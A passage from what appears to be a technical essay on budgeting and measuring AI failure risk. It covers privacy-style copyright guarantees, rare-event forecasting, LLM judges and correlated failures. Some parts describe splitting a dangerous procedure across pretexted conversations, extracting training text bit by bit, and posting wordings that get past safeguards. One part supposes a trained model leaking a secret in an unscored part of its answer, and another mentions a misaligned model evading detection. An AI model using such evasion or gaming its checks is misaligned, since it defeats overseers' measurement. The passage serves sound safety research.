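Under differential privacy, the post-processing rule means that later analysis of a release cannot increase the privacy loss counted for it. Steinke points out that when several organisations hold data on the same people, their separate guarantees still protect against an attacker who combines what they publish, even if the organisations don't coordinate. Each organisation has already counted the privacy loss from its own release, and the sum of these losses bounds the loss from the combined releases.

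A failure ledger instead adds up the chance that each answer is harmful in itself. Suppose an attack requires a 20-step procedure, and somebody asks the assistant about each step in a separate conversation, with a different pretext each time. If every answer is ordinary textbook material, a reviewer would put the failure probability of each at zero. The total would then also be zero, even though the attacker has the whole procedure.

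Someone can also combine the answers much later and where the developer can't see it. The last step might come from next year's version, another company's model or a library book. If the developer had finished its count before then, it would have recorded 19 harmless answers. Counting failures per user would help only if the developer could tell which conversations belong to the same person, and someone planning an attack may well use several accounts.

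For the moderate failure in the example, the premise is close to true. A correct answer about a dose doesn't become wrong because of what the user asks next. The premise fails only for harms that people can assemble from parts, such as dangerous instructions, private facts and copied text. For these, a developer would do better to count each answer by how much it contributes, as epsilon does. Researchers have developed such a measure for copied text.

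### A copyright guarantee modelled on privacy

Language models memorise some of the works they are trained on and can reproduce them. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee against this called *near access-freeness*. It compares the model with a "safe" model whose training data did not include the copyrighted work C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every set E of possible outputs,

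p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x).

With k = 10, for example, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy of C. A model that has never seen a long poem has almost no chance of writing it by accident, so even 1,024 times that probability is very small. A developer who can't set a model's failure probability by design may therefore be able to cap it at a fixed multiple of a trusted model's.

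The formula is the same as differential privacy's, with δ set to zero and ε replaced by k, which is measured in bits. But Vyas and colleagues stress three differences. Near access-freeness limits only how much more likely an output becomes, while differential privacy also limits how much less likely it becomes. Near access-freeness also tolerates a leak of a few bits, because copyright doesn't protect a handful of words, but where privacy is concerned a few bits can reveal a diagnosis. Finally, near access-freeness covers only what the model produces, so the model's weights (the numbers set by training) could contain the entire training set without violating it.

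One of their methods splits the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that the probabilities of all outputs add to 1. Suppose one model outputs a poem half the time, the other outputs a different poem half the time, and both otherwise produce the same ordinary text. Each poem has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never produces either, and k is only 1.

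In this method k varies with the prompt, and Cohen shows that it can become too large to be meaningful. If the underlying training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, a prompt containing only those ideas can retrieve the full text. For example, a request for rhyming advice about getting through life might return all of Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* to a user who had never read any of it.

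### Asking again and again

A fixed k for all prompts rules that out, but Vyas and colleagues state the guarantee for one prompt at a time, and Cohen proved that it doesn't extend to a series of prompts. The proof uses a safe model that returns random bits that don't depend on any work. This model produces a given string of ten bits with a probability of 1 in 1,024. With k = 10, the real model may produce that string with certainty, so it can return ten bits of its training data in every answer. By requesting ten bits at a time, a user can collect a text of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, in 800 queries, although every answer satisfies the guarantee.

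A smaller k slows this but does not stop it. At k = 0.1, the model can still return a single bit that is right 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. If the user asks for each bit about 4,300 times and takes the majority answer, they can recover the same text with 99% certainty after about 34 million queries. The invented assistant handles that many in a little over eight hours.

Cohen's model is built to leak, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. The attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi is better evidence about ordinary models, but it isn't conclusive, because their safeguard differed from the published method and did not hold k fixed, and the attacker had to know which picture to look for. For a ledger, Cohen's theorem matters more, because a guarantee is meant to spare the developer from guessing what models and users will do. Near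 access-freeness does not hold as a fixed limit over repeated queries, but it can still be tracked as a running sum. If the safe model stays the same, m answers together allow a factor of up to 2^(mk), so the bits add up as epsilons do, and the total eventually becomes large enough to allow anything.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a working budget of this kind for a single answer. The system runs a weaker, safe model trained on openly licensed text alongside a stronger one that may have memorised protected books. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), it blends the two models' predictions, moving as close to the stronger model's as an allowance permits. Where the models agree, the blend uses little of the allowance, and the system saves the rest for later tokens. If the prompt looks like the opening of a famous novel, the allowance starts below zero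 and the system takes its first tokens from the safe model alone. The amounts used add up from token to token, so the total limits the whole answer. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the stronger model and the safe one.

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, asked how much such a total guarantees. The answer depends on a passage's *surprisal*, the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the safe model. A budget as large as the surprisal guarantees nothing, because it allows the model to produce the passage with certainty. For a typical 50-token passage from a protected book, the surprisal is about 160 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At the setting He and colleagues used, 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats, well above the surprisal. Even at 0.5 nats per token, where the budget is 100 nats, the guarantee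 only limits the chance of a copy to at most 63%. This limit is weak partly because the budget restricts the average divergence between the models, while the formula above restricts the worst case. In Vijayavallabh's tests, the system copied protected text only at settings where the budget already guaranteed nothing.

Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw several complete answers from the safe model and let a second program choose one. A passage can reach the user only if at least one draw contains it, so by the union bound its probability is at most n times its probability under the safe model, where n is the number of draws. With 64 draws, the passage's log-probability rises by at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, however long the answer is.

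Under this method, the risk of copying a passage adds up differently depending on whether the passage appears in one answer or in pieces across several. The chance that a single answer contains the 50-token passage is at most about 10^(−67.6). Such chances add up like deltas, and if the invented assistant worked this way, a full year of its traffic would bring the total to only about 10^(−57). If the passage comes out in pieces over several answers, the nats add up like epsilons, and the total stays below 160 for only 38 queries. All users who might pool their answers share those 38 queries, which the assistant handles in about a thirtieth of a second.

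The limit of 38 allows for the worst case, in which the program that chooses among the drafts colludes with the users and signals the text to them through its choices. Vijayavallabh suggests that a developer that has vetted this program can drop the limit in practice, though the formal guarantee doesn't improve. The developer would then be relying on its own inspection, although the guarantee was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

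Cohen's own proposal puts the protection into training. If the developer trains the model with differential privacy, the trained model is itself the protected release, and everything users do with it is post-processing, so the number of queries no longer matters. Suppose a user would copy some protected work with probability at most β when working with a model that had never seen it. With the real model, the probability of copying any of the N works in the training data is then at most

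(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

Epsilon multiplies the risk, while the deltas add up over the works, as failure probabilities do. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. With ε at 5, 20,000 works and a negligible δ, a β of one in a billion limits the copying risk to 0.3%, but with a β of one in a million the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. The limit also requires that no protected expression appear in more than one item of the training data. Cohen thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

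### What the past uses up

A privacy budget gets used up because an attacker keeps the information revealed by earlier releases. Most failures leave nothing comparable behind. Suppose the hypothetical assistant has run for six months without a severe failure. The ledger shows 18.25 percentage points charged, half of the year's 36.5. That charge does not raise the risk for the next six months, which is still 17%, the same as it was for the first six when they began.

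The old charges matter even when nothing has gone wrong, because the limit B applies to the whole period as seen from its start and holds only if those charges stand. A developer with a budget of 1% a year that cancelled the charges after every quiet month could run a 1% risk each month, or about 11% over the year. Only future risk can still do harm, so the old charges work as a commitment. They prevent the developer from approving one small risk after another on the grounds that each is small and the earlier ones turned out well.

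For one-off failures, a risk budget limits a rate. It can restart each year because no danger carries over, but somebody also has to judge the rate over a longer period, since a risk of 1% a year comes to 26% over 30 years. Moderate failures work the same way, because one user's illness does not make the next user's answer more dangerous. The number of people harmed does grow, however. By the middle of the year, about 18,250 people have become ill, and the developer may owe them treatment or compensation.

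Leaked information is different because each leak makes the next one more useful to an attacker. Küchler and colleagues cite an attack that extracted sensitive information from Apple's data collection by exploiting repeated observations. If somebody can link one month's releases to the next, renewing the privacy budget every month is not safe. An organisation with a finite budget then has to remove people from its data as their budgets run out and replace them with new people, who bring new budgets. Some secrets expire, as a leaked password does when its owner changes it, but a leaked diagnosis may stay sensitive for life.

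When the developer of the invented assistant switches off an old version after 60 days, that version's exposure ends at 6 billion interactions. If the developer had published the weights, other people could keep running the model, and the developer could neither count their interactions nor stop them. After a year, six such versions would be in circulation. Vyas and colleagues' guarantee about outputs would no longer help, because it does not cover people reconstructing the training data from the model itself. The developer would have to account for the risk of all future use on the day of publication, its last chance to decide against publishing.

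| Harm | What carries over | Period the budget should cover | What justifies a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or moderate failure in a single answer | No added danger | Any fixed period, with a check on the long-run total | The start of a new period |
| Text or instructions collected in pieces | The pieces people already have | As long as the pieces are useful | The complete text or procedure no longer does harm |
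| Leaked personal facts | What attackers have learned | As long as the facts are sensitive | The facts change |
| Published weights | Working copies | As long as anyone runs them | Nothing the developer can do |

Some failures belong in more than one row. A user may discover a wording that gets past the assistant's safeguards and post it online. The failure in the first conversation is over, but failure is now more likely for everyone who reads the post. It stays more likely into the next month or year, until the developer blocks the wording and confirms that the block works.

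## Measuring a probability too small to see

The worked example assumes the assistant's failure probabilities. A real developer has to estimate them, usually without ever having seen a failure if it is as rare as 1 in 100 billion.

### The rule of three

A run without failures is still evidence. The chance that n independent interactions all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the larger p is, the luckier such a run would be. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the developer finds the p at which a clean run has only a 1 in 20 chance:

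(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To bound the probability of the severe failure at 1 in 100 billion, the developer needs 300 billion interactions without such a failure. At 100 million interactions a day, that takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The assistant would go through 50 versions in that time, and the count would restart with each one unless evidence from an old version also applied to the new one.

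| Interactions without a severe failure | Upper bound on p (95%) | Severe failures a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a typical test set) | 3 in 1,000 | 110 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 110,000 |
| 100 million (one day) | 3 in 100 million | 1,095 |
| 6 billion (one version) | 1 in 2 billion | 18 |
| 300 billion (3,000 days) | 1 in 100 billion | 0.365 |

Even a good assistant would probably fail this test. If its true probability of severe failure is 1 in 100 billion per interaction, it will average three severe failures in 300 billion interactions, with only a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of no failures, its true probability would have to be about 1/28 of the developer's target limit. A single failure in n interactions raises the upper bound on the probability from 3/n to 4.7/n.

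The same arithmetic applies to any risk budget. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over some period is at most 1%, a developer needs about 300 such periods without a failure, or about 300 years if the budget is 1% a year.

The developer could run the interactions privately instead of waiting for users. In Broadwater's tests, each question and answer took about 900 tokens, and a language model used another 900 to judge the result. At that rate, 300 billion interactions would use 540 trillion tokens and cost $540 million, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. A large company could conceivably pay that, but it would also need 300 billion test questions that resemble what users will ask.

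### The limits of testing alone

Engineers of aircraft software faced these numbers in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so seeing the first failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

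Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six were removed. They extended the trend to the failure rate an aircraft would need and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also considered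 mathematical models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, and concluded that even all of these together could not validate the reliability that some critical systems required.

The argument has an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly, and some uses of AI fit it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough to confirm a risk as low as one in a billion. If a model makes one critical decision a day, 300 years of decisions come to only about 110,000 test cases, as many interactions as the invented assistant gets in a minute and a half. A developer could run those tests in an afternoon.

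Computing has also become much cheaper. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that engineers could now simulate very long test runs, but that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, below which nobody could prove anything. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

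The rule of three uses very little of that evidence because it treats every passed test alike. Language model researchers have tried to improve on it by using more information about each test, but each of their methods needs an extra assumption.

### Forecasting from near misses

In the study of rare behaviours cited earlier, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If the highest elicitation probability is one in a million in a test of 100 queries and one in 10,000 in a test of 1,000, then a set of a million queries probably includes one with a higher probability still, even if neither test produced the behaviour.

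To extend the trend, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score can take any value, so a straight line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores:

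ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back into a probability gives −ln p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a). Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p by the same proportion. In the example above, −ln p drops by one third, from 13.8 at 100 queries to 9.2 at 1,000. Further drops of one third bring it to 6.1, 4.1 and 2.7. The most dangerous query would therefore succeed 1 time in 460 in a deployment of 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 at 100,000, and 1 in 15 at a million. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

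They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they measured how likely each request was to produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of model, test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

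A risk ledger needs the aggregate risk, and forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 20 on average. For the invented assistant, an error that large could turn the true 6% risk of a severe failure over one version into an estimate of 0.3% or 70%. That range is wide, but a test of 1,000 queries with no failures would by itself be consistent with millions of severe failures over the same period.

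The harmful sentence was a stand-in for dangerous information, which a model can word in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. These forecasts were closer, with an average error of a factor of 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. None of the experiments extended the line by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to the 6 billion interactions of one version would extend it by a factor of 6 million. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work for larger deployments because these need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale.

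### Why the forecast can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give reasons to be more cautious about this forecast. They split its error into parts, which can push the forecast in opposite directions.

Noise usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 event. Its true rarity varies between test sets, but the average on a logarithmic scale is closer to 1 in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. The scores therefore seem to climb faster than they do, which makes the fitted line too steep. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst query about twice as often as they underestimated it.

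The true scores may also curve away from the line. The forecast is too high if they climb more slowly than the line at the far end, and too low if they climb faster.

The most worrying error comes from a kind of query missing from the test set. Say one query in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, and the line would then describe only the ordinary queries. The assistant would still receive the trick 1,000 times a day. No method of drawing the line can fix this if the ordinary queries carry no information about the trick.

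Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured risk as the chance that an answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of another 2,050. Jones and colleagues had drawn each test set and deployment set from a single pool of machine-written requests for the same substance, where an unfamiliar kind of request is less likely to turn up. Their figure of 34% is therefore a poor guide to how often the forecast would be too low for real users.

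Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and train the model so that the first predicts the second. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But a model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer, in a part that isn't scored. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. By the rule of three, that puts an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the leak rate. This is reassuring about the training, but far lower leak rates would still matter over a billion interactions.

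### Making rare failures common

A developer can also estimate a small probability for one query at a time. Angell and colleagues do this with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They sample answers from a second model that resembles the original but gives harmful answers far more often. They then count each harmful answer at a reduced weight, to correct for how much less likely the original model is to give it. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

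(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ),

where P and R are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and the second model, and h is 1 if a judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not.

For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the second model gives the same answer once in ten, each harmful answer from the second model gets a weight of 1/100,000. About 100 of 1,000 answers sampled from the second model will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives about one in a million. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

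In their tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number has only a 5% chance of finding a single case. Such estimates can change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time when asked once, but after 10,000 tries per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 64% for Qwen and 74% for Llama. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% after one try to 27% after 10,000.

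These results provide little support for the method at probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is 20 million times lower than 1 in 10,000. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but if the second model rarely gives the particular harmful answers that the original would give, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

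Jones and colleagues' forecast deals with how risk varies between queries, while importance sampling deals with how answers to the same query vary, as Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. A developer needs both, because p for the whole assistant is an average over everything users ask. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the set they covered was little more than twice the size of the set they were based on.

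Pernice and Aranguri's own method, which also uses a less safe second model, needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They tested it on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and measured how well it picked out the requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. This helps in deciding which requests to investigate, but a ledger adds up the requests' probabilities, and a method that ranks requests well can still get those probabilities wrong.

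Other techniques need no second model because they break a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. If a one-in-a-billion event consists of nine stages, and each stage leads to the next 1 time in 10, a thousand samples at each stage are enough for a rough estimate of all nine. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers use methods of this general kind. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling, on both large and small models.

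In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several such methods on very small models, with one to four layers, where they knew the true probabilities. These lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method scored best depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates.

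An estimate of zero is the worst possible error in a risk ledger, because the developer would add nothing to the total for a real risk, however many interactions followed. A cautious developer would prefer the method that overestimates, and accept sometimes holding back a safe model. Even the rarest events in this comparison were 100 times more common than the severe failure in the example.

### A hundred answers to the same question

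A tester without a second model or access to a model's inner workings can still ask the same questions many times. Broadwater borrowed this idea from electronics, where engineers shake and heat a device to expose its weaknesses quickly. When Broadwater asked four models 90 questions three times each, as an ordinary benchmark might, they scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 for safety. With up to 100 answers per question, the share of questions with no failures fell for every model, and failures appeared in categories that had shown none.

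Broadwater found that 20 to 50 answers per question were enough for a stable estimate when the failure rate was a few per cent, as in its experiment. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, 50 answers will almost always contain no failures, so the estimate will be stable at zero but wrong.

The statistics treat each answer as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that answers may be linked, for instance through the servers that produce them, which would make the uncertainty larger than it appears. The problem is greatest in the main experiment, which ran at temperature zero. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely next word, so in principle the 100 answers to a question should be identical. Any differences come from small irregularities in the computation, and the 100 answers may provide little more information than one.

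Repetition also adds no new questions. If one kind of question in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 90 will miss it 91% of the time, however many times the tester asks each question. Broadwater partly accounts for this when comparing temperatures, by calculating the margins of error from the variation between questions.

The comparison with electronics is also weak because heat reliably makes most devices fail sooner, while the equivalent stress doesn't always make a model fail more often. Broadwater stressed models by raising the temperature setting, which makes their choice of words more random. In a preliminary test of Google's Gemma 3N, the higher setting raised the failure rate from 5.5% to 7.6%, but for GPT-OSS 20B a moderate increase lowered the rate from about 8% to 3%. A tester therefore can't assume that the failure rate under a setting meant to be harsh is an upper limit on the rate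 in normal use.

### Counting failures in live traffic

Once the assistant is in use, the developer no longer has to guess what people will ask, and it takes only 43 minutes to collect the 3 million interactions needed to bound a failure's probability at one in a million. The moderate failure happens about 100 times a day, so ten days of traffic would give about 1,000 cases and an estimate accurate to within about 6%, if the developer recognised every case.

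Published studies of live use show how small this kind of error can be. Sharma and colleagues reported severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If the conversations are independent, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 6% either way, which gives a range of 0.072% to 0.080%. OpenAI's October 2025 figures are shares of weekly users. Per billion users, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be 700,000 people, and the 0.15% with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent would be 1.5 million.

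All these rates are hundreds of times higher than the moderate failure's rate. A failure with a probability of one in a million would appear 1.5 times on average in a sample of 1.5 million conversations, and 22% of such samples would contain no cases. To measure it, the developer would have to screen a large part of the traffic. Even screening all the traffic would not be enough for the severe failure, because the first case would take almost three years to appear, on average, and would already be a catastrophe.

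Near misses are more useful. Jones and colleagues suggest calculating elicitation probabilities for live queries and watching the highest one. If it climbs, the developer can forecast how much longer the model can run at an acceptable risk, and can act before anything goes wrong. Live queries would also reveal changes in what users ask, which a test set collected before release can't do. The developer would have to sample many responses to each query, or find a way to estimate its risk with less compute.

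### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Nobody can read 100 million interactions a day, so developers use a language model as a judge. A judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless interactions, which is excellent by most standards, would still raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with the assistant's 100 real moderate failures.

| In one day | Interactions | Flagged by the judge |
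|---|---|---|
| Real moderate failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless interactions | 99,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 100 million | about 10,090 |

Even if the judge catches 90% of the real failures, as in the table, fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would estimate the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, about 100 times the true rate.

The obvious correction is to subtract the expected false alarms. If f is the judge's false-positive rate, s the share of real failures it catches, and r the share of all interactions it flags, then

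p = (r − f)/(s − f).

This works only if the developer knows f very precisely. A mistake of 1%, such as taking f to be 1.00 in 10,000 when it is really 1.01, changes the estimate by 100 cases a day, the same as the number of real failures. To measure f with a standard error of 1%, the developer would need 10,000 confirmed false alarms, and so about 100 million interactions known to be harmless.

Checking the flags by hand is more practical. At two minutes each, 10,000 flags take 333 hours, a day's work for about 42 people. This removes the false alarms, but the reviewers never see the failures that the judge missed. If they also read a random sample of 10,000 interactions that the judge passed and found no failures, then by the rule of three the judge could still be missing up to 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 a day, which is 300 times the true number of moderate failures. A judge with a low false-positive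 rate on harmless conversations may also have a higher one on conversations that only look dangerous, such as a discussion of poisons in a detective novel, and a second judge may wrongly flag the same ones.

For the severe failure, the judge would raise about 10 million false alarms for each real case if it made the same number of mistakes.

Better sampling methods don't remove this problem. Importance sampling estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer, whether or not the judge is right. In the earlier example, each harmful answer had a weight of 1/100,000 because the original model so rarely gives it. A harmless answer that both models give equally often has a weight of 1. If the judge wrongly flags just one such answer among 1,000 samples, the estimate jumps from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors could affect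 their estimates. Their judge may almost never flag a plain refusal by mistake, but an estimate of 5 in a trillion requires an error rate too low for anyone to verify.

False positives distort the count more when the failure is rarer. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would account for about 150 of the 1,140 severe cases in Sharma and colleagues' sample, or 13%. That is twice the uncertainty from chance, but it would not change their main finding. Without a second check, the same judge would be useless for counting one-in-a-million failures.

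### Reworded questions and unseen harm

An estimate also goes out of date when users change how they ask. For the request that Angell and colleagues put at 5 in a trillion, the worst rewording had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher.

At very low failure rates, a few unusual queries can add more risk than all the others combined. The invented assistant has an expected 0.365 severe failures a year. If somebody finds a wording that causes a severe failure 19% of the time (the rate for the reworded request about xenophobia), using it twice adds 0.38 expected failures. Two interactions out of 36.5 billion would roughly double the year's risk, and the developer could not have predicted them from any sample of ordinary traffic.

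Schwarzer and Niekum measured how such a change affects the forecast. In the password game, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. Jones and colleagues did not test such a change. They hoped that past queries would often resemble future ones, but noted that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly between users of the same program.

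Some failures are never counted. A user who falls ill after a wrong answer about a medicine may not connect the illness to the answer, and a judge that reads the conversation may not detect the error. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm in ways that evade detection.

Unnoticed failures weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the developer would notice only a share d of failures, the chance that one interaction produces a failure it notices is pd. A run of n interactions with nothing noticed therefore shows only that pd is below about 3/n, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(nd). If half of severe failures go unnoticed, the 3,000 days become 6,000, and if nine in ten do, they become 30,000, or 82 years. The developer can't learn d from the failures it has noticed.

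## When failures share a cause

Even with a perfect estimate of p, a developer can't tell whether failures will come one at a time or all at once. If two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause produces several failures. For example, if a nuclear plant keeps two backup generators in one basement, a flood can stop both. An engineer who multiplied their individual failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk of losing both.

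### What copies of a model have in common

Copies of a language model differ much less than two pumps of the same design, which wear out at different rates and under different maintenance crews. The invented assistant runs on many machines at once, but every copy has the same weights and usually the same standing instructions, tools and reference documents, and an update changes all the copies together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that organisations list such shared dependencies in their risk inventories and have them independently reviewed. Copies can also react to the same event. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), purchasing agents all decide to buy when one supplier's price jumps.

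Shared weights alone don't make failures coincide, though. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model tends to get certain questions right or wrong together, as it might if they all depended on the same missing knowledge. Within one model, Ali detected no such pattern when each answer was drawn independently, but did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

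The model's weights determine how likely the assistant is to fail on each question. Given those probabilities, separate conversations can fail independently, but failures still cluster when many people ask a question the assistant often gets wrong. Suppose a news story leads 100,000 users to ask about one medicine on the same afternoon, and the assistant gets the answer wrong half the time. That produces 50,000 moderate failures, as many as it normally has in 500 days.

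*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* puts the correlation between failures of agents that share a base model near 1, so the agents nearly always fail together or not at all. That is plausible for identical agents facing the same event, but Ali's result suggests it is too high for unrelated conversations.

### The same average in bursts

Suppose the assistant still averages 0.365 severe failures a year, but they come in bursts of 1,000, perhaps because a bad update makes many copies give the same dangerous help before anybody notices. Bursts then happen an average of 0.000365 times a year.

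| | Independent failures | Bursts of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures expected per year | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 31% | 0.04% |
| Average time between events | 2.7 years | 2,740 years |
| People injured per event | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Injuries expected per year | 3,650 | 3,650 |

The union bound of 36.5% is valid in both cases, but for the bursts it is 1,000 times the true chance, and it doesn't measure the size of the event. A developer who compared the true chances with an aggregate risk budget of 1% a year would reject the assistant with independent failures and approve the one with bursts, although both injure the same number of people on average. A budget for aggregate risk therefore needs a second limit, on how much harm a single event can do.

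Bursts also weaken the evidence from a clean record. By the rule of three, 300 billion interactions without a severe failure imply that p is below 1 in 100 billion. If failures come in bursts of 1,000, the same record only implies that the rate of bursts is below that level, so p could be as high as 1 in 100 million.

The developer can check whether moderate failures cluster, because they are common enough to count. If they are independent, the daily count has a mean of 100 and a variance of about 100. If they came in bursts of 1,000, the mean would still be 100, but the variance would be 100,000 and about nine days in ten would have no failures. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the typical burst size, or the exact size if all bursts are equally large. Severe failures may cluster differently, however, because they can have different causes.

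A shared cause can also act slowly. Suppose one version in 100 has a flaw that makes severe failures 100 times as likely as the average, and the other 99 versions never have any. The long-run average is unchanged, but a flawed version would have six severe failures over its 60 days, and the chance of at least one severe failure in a year is about 6%. Unlike in a burst that happens within minutes, the developer has time to respond. The first failure is strong evidence of a flaw, and withdrawing the version prevents most of the rest.

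### Two checks with the same blind spot

Developers often add a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the assistant's model produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 interactions, and two checks each miss 1 in 1,000 of these answers. If the misses are independent, the two checks together miss 1 in a million. A dangerous answer then reaches a user once in 100 billion interactions, which is the severe failure rate in the example.

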